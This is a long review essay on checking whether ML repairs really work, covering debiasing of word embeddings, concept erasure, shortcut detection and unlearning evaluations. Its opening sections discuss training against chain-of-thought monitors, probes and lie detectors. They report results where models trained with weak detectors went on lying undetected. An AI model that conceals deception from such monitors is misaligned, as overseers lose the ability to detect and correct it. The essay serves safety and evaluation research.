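Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on tools that read a model's reasoning or internal states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that doing so produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. On this view, developers should train only on the final output and keep every method of analysing how the model reached it out of training, because they need those methods to detect misbehaviour and training on them removes that ability where it is most needed.

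Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes both passages and accepts that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends one version. In that version, rewards based on a system's interpreted thoughts would change only what the system wants, and it would still learn its beliefs from failed predictions. The system would then gain nothing by distorting its beliefs to earn reward. Separating wants from beliefs in a neural network seems very hard, so this is still a research direction, not a method.

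Neel Nanda thinks researchers should study training on model internals. All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify through internals, such as having a model behave well even when it isn't observed. If such training makes linear probes fail, other interpretability methods may still work. Nanda also doubts that internals have yet proved useful for auditing, apart from probes that detect misuse, so a ban on training on them might protect little.

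Bronson Schoen replied that the objection depends on having a detector that was kept out of training. If developers train on a model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they need some other evidence to tell whether the flaw is gone or the detector no longer picks it up. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks they should instead have to show that it does not before they adopt it.

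*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which reports this exchange, proposes dividing checks between training and evaluation. Its author expects strong and varied checks to improve the model when used in training, provided that others are kept for the final test. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asks for a stricter division, in which developers train on nothing remotely similar to the reserved test. The author replies that a model may not behave well in high-stakes situations if its training never included anything close to them. The post also notes that developers can act on what a check finds without penalising the model for it, for example by closing the loophole in the training task, or by turning the case into a general principle and training the model on that.

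The experiments do not support a blanket rule, because the same kind of intervention can make a repair succeed or fail. The post summarises work by the research organisation FAR in which models trained with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies went on to lie more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught over 80% of lies, when training strongly limited how far the model could move from an honest original, or when preference training was used.

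*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents evidence against a total ban on training against probes. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers and dishonesty both fell. New linear probes then reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the scores on the original models. Nanda had expected that repeatedly retraining a probe would make a model hard to read. That did not happen here, but training lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and some later layers did become harder to read when the team rebuilt the probes from scratch each time.

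Those AUROCs also bear on a narrower question than the one Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz raise. The researchers tested the new probes mainly on existing labelled text, which the trained models read but did not write. The results show that the models still represent harmfulness and dishonesty. Someone verifying a repair needs to know whether a probe would catch the harmful or dishonest answers that a trained model still produces, and the results don't show that.

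How much a developer loses by training on a check depends on what other evidence remains. In the programming task, hidden tests can expose cheating even if the monitors stop working, so the developer loses little by training against a monitor. If a probe is the only known way to detect a flaw, a developer who trains on it has no way left to verify the fix. Most cases fall between these two, and for them the division of checks that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends is sensible, as long as developers test the reserved checks instead of assuming they still work.

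Models with planted flaws make such a test possible. Developers can apply the intended fix to separate copies of these models, training against the same check, and then measure how often the reserved checks detect the flaw in the copies that still have it. In the Aether runs, checks usually lost accuracy gradually, so running a reserved check partway through the real training could give early warning. But once developers change the fix in response to the result, they have used that check to choose the fix, so it is no longer held out.

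## Checking that a bias or shortcut is gone

Some of the clearest examples of a fix that passed its own test come from attempts to remove bias from word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a widely used embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by its projection on a gender direction:

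$$\text{bias}(w) = \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{he} - \mathbf{she})$$

A positive value means the word leans towards "he". Their fix set the projection to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a new embedding that concentrated gender information in one coordinate, which users could drop. Both teams confirmed their fixes with the same projection. The first fix was almost certain to pass, because it removes nearly the same quantity that the check measures.

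In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) applied two checks that don't use the gender direction. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words by the original projection and clustered them into two groups without using the labels. They also trained a new classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested whether it could predict which way the other 4,000 had originally leaned. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy on either check.

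| Fix | Clustering, before → after | New classifier, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the projection | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.25% → 88.88% |
| Train a new embedding | 100% → 85.6% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

As a small example of how this can happen, let "he" be (1, 0) and "she" be (−1, 0), so that the first coordinate is the gender direction. Suppose "nurse" is (−3, 2), "receptionist" (−2, 3), "captain" (2, −3) and "pilot" (3, −2). The fix sets the first coordinate of all four words to zero, so their bias is zero. But the sign of the second coordinate still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "pilot". In the real embeddings, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

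Some of the remaining separation may not be gender bias. The most male-leaning words included "training_camp", "teammates" and "knee_surgery", and words about sport would probably cluster together even if the training text had no gender pattern. A complete fix would probably still give an accuracy above 50%, but the exact figure is unknown without a reference embedding trained on text with no gender pattern. The two checks also rank the fixes in opposite orders, but the comparison is loose because the fixes started from different embeddings.

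### Erasing what a linear probe can read

In the example, the two groups still have different averages on the second coordinate. Later methods of *concept erasure*, which removes information about an attribute from a model's internal representations, also eliminate such differences. LEACE, for example, changes the representations as little as possible while giving both groups the same average in every direction, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe performing at chance on those data is therefore no evidence about new data. The 2016 check had much the same problem.

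Even on the same data, equal averages can hide a lot. He and colleagues study hospitals that share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospitals don't want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one, and that erasure leaves a single coordinate with these values:

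| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 4 | 10 |
| No collapsed lung | −6 | 0 |

The coordinate averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2 for patients with a tube and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 for the others, so a fitted linear probe does not detect the tube. Ranking patients by the coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.64 for the tube, below the 0.8 from ranking them by diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate perfectly separates those with a tube from those without one. An auditor who compared only the two AUROCs might miss this and conclude that the coordinate reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

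If the coordinate is *aW* + *bZ*, where *W* is 1 for a collapsed lung and *Z* is 1 for a tube, then giving patients with and without tubes the same overall average requires 0.8*a* + *b* = 0.2*a*, so *b* = −0.6*a*. Hiding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis requires *b* = 0. Both hold only if *a* is also 0, and then the coordinate no longer helps with the diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for linear information whenever the task and the attribute are associated. In their experiments, information about the attribute remained among examples with the same task label after LEACE in all four image models tested on pairs of facial attributes. Chest-tube status also remained detectable within each diagnosis in real X-rays. Developers therefore have to decide whether the flaw is any link to the attribute or only what the representation reveals about it beyond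 the task label, because a model can pass a check for one and fail a check for the other.

LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports almost fully erasing gender from a set of word embeddings, with probe accuracy falling to near chance, an improvement on the fixes that Gonen and Goldberg tested. The attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, so the check should also measure how much other information was lost. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Chance accuracy may mean that the attribute is gone or that detecting it requires a better probe.

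### An adversary at chance

Another way to remove an attribute is to train the model against a classifier that tries to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, from which one classifier predicted the sentiment and a second, the *adversary*, predicted the author's race. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on location and wording.) The adversary learned to lower its own error, while the encoder learned to lower the sentiment error and raise the adversary's:

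$$\text{encoder's loss} = \text{sentiment error} - \text{adversary's error}$$

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The same thing happened when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user:

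| Main task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Measured by the new classifier, the fix removed only between 16% and 59% of the accuracy above chance, even though the adversary's near-50% accuracy in every row suggested complete removal. A likely reason is that the adversary had to keep adjusting to a changing encoder, whereas the new classifier had time to learn from a fixed one. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy for race and sentiment to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. Tripling the weight on a single adversary gave a worse result, 60.2%.

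The adversary and the new classifier have the same architecture, so they should share most of their blind spots. But the encoder trained against only the adversary, so a new classifier of the same kind was enough to expose the failure. Recomputing the projection on the debiased word embeddings would not have been enough.

### Why a better map can leave the shortcut in place

A *shortcut* is a feature, such as the ruler beside a mole, that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Unlike probes, saliency maps (the heatmaps from the ruler repair) are meant to show whether a model uses a shortcut or only represents it.

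Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models with planted shortcuts. In one experiment, a model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers had added a hospital tag to all training images of children before puberty. They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a basic gradient map on tagged images, the similarity was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for a model that ignored it. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the similarity was higher for the model without the shortcut (0.76) than for the model with it (0.71). A map that still highlights the cue after a fix can therefore be a false alarm. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background,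 even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know about the possible shortcut did not clearly reject the flawed model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, the only group to reject it used a *concept activation* method, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. After a fix, developers know about the original shortcut, but they are in the same position as the uninformed participants for any new one.

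*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model had learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On images without the square, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A shortcut that always appears in the same place can therefore be detected even on images that lack it, if someone picks the right kind of map and thinks to look there.

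Training a model against its saliency map can also clean up the map without removing the shortcut. Many maps use the gradient, which measures how the model's score responds to a tiny change in a pixel. Suppose a marker's brightness *s* runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the marker adds 4*s* to the score for cancer, so the gradient is 4. Developers then penalise that gradient, and training replaces 4*s* with a curve that is flat near 0, rises steeply around 0.5 and is flat again near 1. Every training image has either no marker or a fully visible one, so the gradient is zero on all of them and the map no longer highlights the marker, even though adding it still raises the score by 4.

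Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how far maps and behaviour diverge. Their networks classified pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs, with a coloured square, the type of background or an overall tint as the shortcut. Training on the explanations raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with the shortcut assigned at random by at most 1.6 points on average. Training without maps, on images with everything but the clothing masked out, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Masking worked less well for the tint, which covers the clothing too. All these accuracy gains are probably a little too high, because they chose the strength of each fix by its score on the same test.

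### Adding or removing the cue

A more direct check is to add or remove the suspected cue, as in the pasting test for rulers. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to decide which of their models were flawed in the first place. They added the cue to images without it and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%.

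*Stable but Wrong* (2026) applies a similar test before and after a repair. Adding a small patch associated with automobiles changed 33.5% of the flawed model's predictions on 9,000 images of other things. After a short retraining on counterexamples, the patch changed about 10.1%. It changed 1.2% of the predictions of a comparable model that had never learned the shortcut, so about 28% of the excess over that model remained after the repair (8.9 of 32.3 points). The repaired model's accuracy on real automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the repair had succeeded.

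Some newer explanation methods work by making such changes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides one concept at a time, and its scores rose as a model relied more on a planted shortcut (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) edits the image or the text given to a model that uses both. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts with no false alarms, but the tests used small groups of inputs. Such methods could help developers find candidate cues to test directly.

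### When another shortcut takes over

Direct tests cover only the cues that someone thought of, and removing one cue can make another matter more. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of city and country cars in which 95% of the training images had a matching background and 95% had a matching object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues did not match. One fix used labels for the background to give more weight to groups of images with high error:

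| Mismatched cue | Accuracy lost before the fix | Accuracy lost after it |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 14.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Object only | 11.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Both | 68.5 points | 56.5 points |

A developer who repeated only the background test would have seen the background loss shrink by more than two thirds and missed that the loss from a mismatched object had more than doubled. When the researchers used labels for the object instead, the background loss rose from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

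Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the other cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a different explanation, based on a simplified linear model in which the evidence adds up. Suppose the car itself contributes 3 towards the right answer, the background 4 and the object 5, and a mismatched cue counts against the right answer instead. The model is right when the total is positive. The fix then removes the background's contribution:

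| Test image | Before the fix | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Background mismatched | 3 − 4 + 5 = 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Object mismatched | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Both mismatched | 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The model now fails when the object is mismatched, even though the object's weight is still 5. Before the fix, a matching background helped outweigh the misleading object. The worst case improves from −6 to −2, and Alavi proves that in this model the worst case never gets worse as a fix covers more cues. In tests on real bird photographs, removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%.

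The car results fit this explanation, since the loss with both cues mismatched shrank. Li and colleagues' results for CutMix, a general technique that pastes pieces of training images into one another, do not fit it. CutMix raised the background loss from 15.3 to 45.0 points and the loss with both cues mismatched from 69.2 to 86.5, so the network probably did come to rely more on the background. Both mechanisms seem to occur, and developers need results for every combination of cues to tell them apart.

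Tests that count changed answers can miss shortcuts, as the same example shows. Before the fix, if both cues match, swapping only the background lowers the total from 12 to 4, and swapping only the object lowers it to 2. Neither swap changes the answer, though together the two cues can outweigh the car. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts, a test that counted changed answers found none of them in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in the model's score found all eight. Developers should therefore record scores as well as answers when they add or remove a cue.

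### Finding a location and editing it

Developers sometimes find where a model seems to store something, edit that part, and treat the changed behaviour as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly. To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the internal state at one place and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. For a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

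They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, and compared its success at each layer with the tracing result for that fact and layer. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

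The 94.7% needs some care because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. But the high success rates make the problem for verification worse, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success at the suspected location is weak evidence that the location was right. Hase and colleagues found many studies that had validated a location by editing it. A fairer test would also make the same edit at other locations, as a control.

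Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report a related gap in image classifiers. They run the same image with and without a cue, such as a background. At one layer, they replace the internal state at the cue's position with the state from the run without the cue, and measure how much of the cue's effect disappears:

$$W = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after replacement}}{\text{original score} - \text{score without the cue}}$$

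A *W* near 1 means that replacing the state at the cue's original position undoes the cue's effect, and a *W* near 0 means that the replacement does almost nothing. Wang and Lu found that information about the cue first spreads to other positions while *W* is still high. In deeper layers *W* falls and the replacement no longer undoes the effect, so a check of only the original position could miss a cue that still influences the answer. Wang and Lu use *W* to choose the layer for a repair, so locating a cue may be more useful when the method measures the effect of an intervention like the planned fix.

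### Choosing checks for a bias or shortcut repair

Each of these checks can miss a residual flaw or raise a false alarm:

| Check | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or swap the cue, and record scores | Whether the answers depend on a named cue | Cues that nobody named, and edits that leave the cue in place or damage the object |
| Accuracy for every combination of known cues | Whether the fix made another known cue more harmful | Unknown cues; eight cues already give 256 combinations |
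| New linear and nonlinear classifiers on new data, within each task label | Whether the attribute is still readable | Whether the model uses it |
| Clusters and nearest neighbours | Whether old groupings survive without a chosen direction | Groupings by topic can look like bias |
| Saliency maps | Which visible cues to test next | Blur and tint, and false alarms on sound models |

The first check should count most when developers can name the shortcut, since it measures the flaw itself. A new classifier matters more when other people will use the representations, as with word embeddings or shared X-ray data, because the developers can't know how they will use the information.

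Edits meant to change a cue need to be tested themselves. When Alavi used generative models to make the edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. If the original cue is still in the picture, a repaired model can pass the test even if it still relies on that cue. Developers can guard against this by testing the unrepaired model on the same edited images, where its output should change substantially, and by having a person inspect a sample of the images.

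Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error under the tested edits, with an allowance for edits that wrongly alter the object. The calculation requires labelled images and inspected edits that were not used to find the shortcuts or train the fix. In the bird experiment, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit does not cover cues outside the tested edits. When a fix covered four of the eight planted shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

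## Checking that knowledge has been removed

Sometimes the flaw is information a model has learned, such as a private detail, a copyrighted text or instructions for making a weapon. Developers then try to make the model unlearn it. Unlearning can mean three things, and a check that suits one can give the wrong result for another.

Suppose a language model learned from a leaked file that a certain person was born in 1962. *Suppression* means the model no longer states the date, which a refusal or a filter on its answers can achieve. *Erasure* means the model no longer contains the date, so even someone who can read and retrain its weights cannot recover it. *Untraining* means the model behaves as if it had never seen the file. If the person's own website also gives the date and stays in the training data, a correctly untrained model still answers "1962". A test that counts this answer as a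 failure is therefore valid for suppression but not for untraining. A model that refuses every question about the person would pass this test without being untrained, because a model that had never seen the file would have no reason to refuse.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by asking what would happen if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it been 1949, the weights after a complete fix should not be predictably different. If θ stands for the weights after training, *U*(θ) for the weights after the fix and *Y* for the correct answer, the mutual information between the last two must be zero:

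$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

For untraining, the standard is a retrained reference model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that such a model often gets the deleted examples right, because it generalises from similar ones. How far accuracy on example *i* should fall depends on its *memorisation score*:

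$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

A classifier might label a mislabelled photograph of a cat "chair" 95% of the time if the photograph was in its training data with that label, and 1% of the time otherwise, so a perfect fix would lower the figure by 94 percentage points. For a correctly labelled cat photograph, the classifier might answer "cat" 99% of the time if the photograph was in its training data and 98% of the time otherwise, so a fix that lowers accuracy on it to zero has removed too much.

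Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for the broader aim of removing a whole concept when the *forget set* (the data chosen for deletion) holds only some examples of it. They give the example of deleting one star and two circles from a dataset with many other circles. The untrained model still recognises circles, whereas a model that has unlearned the concept does not. Developers usually want the whole concept removed when it involves weapons instructions, so they need test cases from outside the forget set. Even deleting all the relevant training data may not suppress the unwanted output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still produce images that resemble him.

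### Measuring what the training lowered

A language model's ordinary training lowers the following loss on each text *x*, which makes the text more probable:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One basic unlearning method that Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe in *Unlearning in LLMs* raises this loss on the forget set instead. Others train the model to prefer different answers. An evaluation that then measures the probability of the same text, or accuracy on questions about it, repeats the training objective, much as the projection did for word embeddings.

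The test can also influence the removal through the choice of settings. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove biology knowledge from the language models Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used LLMU, which raises the loss, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. They tried settings until accuracy on the biology questions fell below 20% while the model's general abilities stayed acceptable. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but always answered would score about 25%. A score below 20% therefore mostly means that the model is not answering.

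Doshi and Stickland then varied the questions by translating them, replacing technical terms, or putting five solved questions from another subject in front. The table gives results for the original questions and for whichever variant raised accuracy most. The share of questions answered is estimated by dividing overall accuracy by accuracy among answered questions.

| Model and method | Overall accuracy | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
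|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7% → 26% | 16% → 48% | 47% → 54% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 10% → 30% | 25% → 96% | 39% → 31% |
| Llama, LLMU | 12% → 40% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% |
| Llama, RMU | 14% → 38% | 40% → 89% | 34% → 42% |

Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 65% and Llama 70%. Overall accuracy roughly tripled in every row, for different reasons. The Llama model treated with LLMU was nearly as accurate as the original on the questions it answered, so it still had most of its knowledge despite the refusals. The Zephyr model treated with RMU mainly stopped refusing, and its 31% is not far above guessing, especially since it is the best result from many variants. The largest relative rise in the paper was on computer security questions, from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the guessing rate. Yet that model was right on 47% of the questions it answered, the same as before unlearning. Developers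 should record refusals separately from wrong answers, because overall accuracy mixes the two.

Examining a model's internal states can reveal knowledge that the model refuses to state. Copying those states into the original model has already shown how much a model that answers "I don't know" can retain. A negative result from a probe is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a probe reads the activations that a particular input produces, and the weights may hold information that this input doesn't activate. Deeb and Roger note that probes detect little knowledge in models treated with RMU, although the right prompts can still draw it out.

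### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests change the weights directly. When Doshi and Stickland trained their four biology models for 1,000 steps on general web text, accuracy returned to between 60% and 71%, often within 100 steps. That little unrelated text could hardly have taught the models so much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the fix.

Retraining on the deleted material itself is harder to interpret. If a model relearns a birthday after seeing it again, the knowledge may have been hidden, or the model may have just learned it from the test. Earlier tests dealt with this by measuring how fast the knowledge returned, but Deeb and Roger objected that nobody knew how fast a model without the knowledge would learn it.

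They solved the problem by splitting the facts. Each experiment used five groups of 157 facts, chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They applied the fix to all five groups, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't supply the answers in the fifth group. They also unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that the fix could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

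The *recovery rate* is the repaired model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In 2024 it was at least 88% for every method tested on facts from the model's original training, as long as the fix had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had survived even after allowing for them. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean the repaired model scored 61.6%. Its margin over the 25% expected from guessing would then be 81% of the original's.

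The result was different for facts that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%. Deeb and Roger also ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the birth years, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, this control would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so the two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. Knowledge from fine-tuning seems easier to remove, though this was a single dataset. A method that looks good on planted facts, such as the invented authors in *OpenUnlearning*, may do much worse on what a model learned in its original training.

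A low recovery rate does not prove erasure. Deeb and Roger tried to defeat their own test with a model that hid some birth years while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%, revealing the hidden knowledge. But they expect the test to fail if a fix hides each fact in a different part of the network. The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

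### When the test supplies the knowledge

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual conclusion that unlearning fails. They argue that a test that heavily retrains or prompts a model may itself introduce the knowledge it then detects.

Their clearest evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a small language model released before the 200 fictional authors in a standard benchmark were invented. The team trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions from the set. It should have had to guess, but its accuracy rose significantly. The questions must share some pattern that reveals the answers, such as a typical style for the correct option. A relearning test on this benchmark would therefore appear to show recovered knowledge in a model that never had any.

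This weakens some relearning results more than others. Doshi and Stickland's finding is largely unaffected, because general web text contains no such pattern. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, the never-taught control shows that the birth years revealed almost nothing about one another. They had no such control for the facts from the original training, so some of the 88% may reflect skill at answering that kind of question.

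The argument about prompts is less secure. In an earlier experiment, Łucki and others had searched for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make an unlearned model answer biology questions, and reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 of them. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed with the information available:

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

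The string is long enough to contain the answers, but it may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers total at most 20 bits. Any other answers in the string would have had to come from the models used in the search, one of which was the original model, which still had the knowledge.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on the biology test until it had memorised it. They used seven questions to optimise a string on that model and gave it to an ordinary copy, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can carry knowledge into a model. But the string might instead have helped the copy use what it already knew. Optimising a second string on a model that had not memorised the test would have distinguished between the two explanations.

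The result of the check also depends on how the model has to answer. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Relearning was faster when its format matched the one used for unlearning. One unlearning method made it harder than in the original model to draw out written answers with a short prompt, and another made it easier.

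Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they suggest stating a budget for how much it may add. *Downstream task awareness* means that the test should cover the ways people will use the model, with results reported separately for each format.

The first principle matters most for erasure and untraining. Suppose the concern is what strangers can make a freely downloadable model do. If the model relearns dangerous instructions from five harmless examples, that is a problem whichever explanation is correct. But if a stranger would have to supply the instructions first, the model's relearning them is not evidence against the fix.

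### A control that never had the knowledge

The relearning test in *OpenUnlearning* already used a model that never had the knowledge as its control. Suppose such a test gives these invented results, where the original model shows the highest score to expect:

| Model | Accuracy before the test | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Repaired | 27% | 60% |
| Never taught | 26% | 45% |

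By the recovery rate, 60/82 or 73% of the knowledge came back. But the never-taught model also improved by 19 points, and only the repaired model's lead over it counts as evidence of knowledge that survived:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never taught}}} = \frac{60 - 45}{82 - 45} \approx 41\%$$

This is a rough measure, since accuracy may not rise in proportion to knowledge. The never-taught model should have the same size and the same other training data. It should also go through the unlearning procedure, because the procedure can make a network easier or harder to retrain regardless of what it knows. The developers should choose the amount of retraining before seeing any results, and repeat the test with several random seeds.

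Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show how much the control can change a verdict. They test image classifiers that should have forgotten one class, such as cats, by retraining only the last layer, using artificial inputs instead of real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model treated with a method called Bad Teacher went from recognising 1% of the forgotten class to 96% on average. A model that had only been trained further on the other classes went from 0% to 32%, about the same as models retrained without the class, which went from 0% to 33%. Without that comparison, the 32% would look like a partial failure to forget. Features learned from nine classes are evidently enough to recognise some images of the tenth.

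Dehghani and colleagues report the excess over the retrained model for the forgotten class where it is largest. By that measure, even the method with 32% has an excess of 0.18 on a scale up to 1. Picking the largest of ten differences exaggerates the excess, so the averages better indicate whether a method leaves knowledge behind.

### Comparing a repair with several retrained models

One retrained model is a poor standard because training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data differ. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten models without one CIFAR-10 class and used the differences among them as the normal range. They compared networks internally with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how closely two networks agree on which pairs of images are similar, with 1 meaning complete agreement. They also retrained each model on five images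 of the forgotten class and counted how many passes through the data it needed to recognise 90% of that class.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class | Passes to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
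| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | not reached in 3 runs |

All four unlearning methods look as good as retraining when judged by accuracy, but their CKA scores all fall outside the normal range of 0.777 to 0.836, so none of them achieved untraining. The SSD and POUR-D models also relearned the forgotten class sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that some knowledge survived. SCRUB's quick recovery is harder to interpret because its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero, as it would if the model were assigning every input to the forgotten class.

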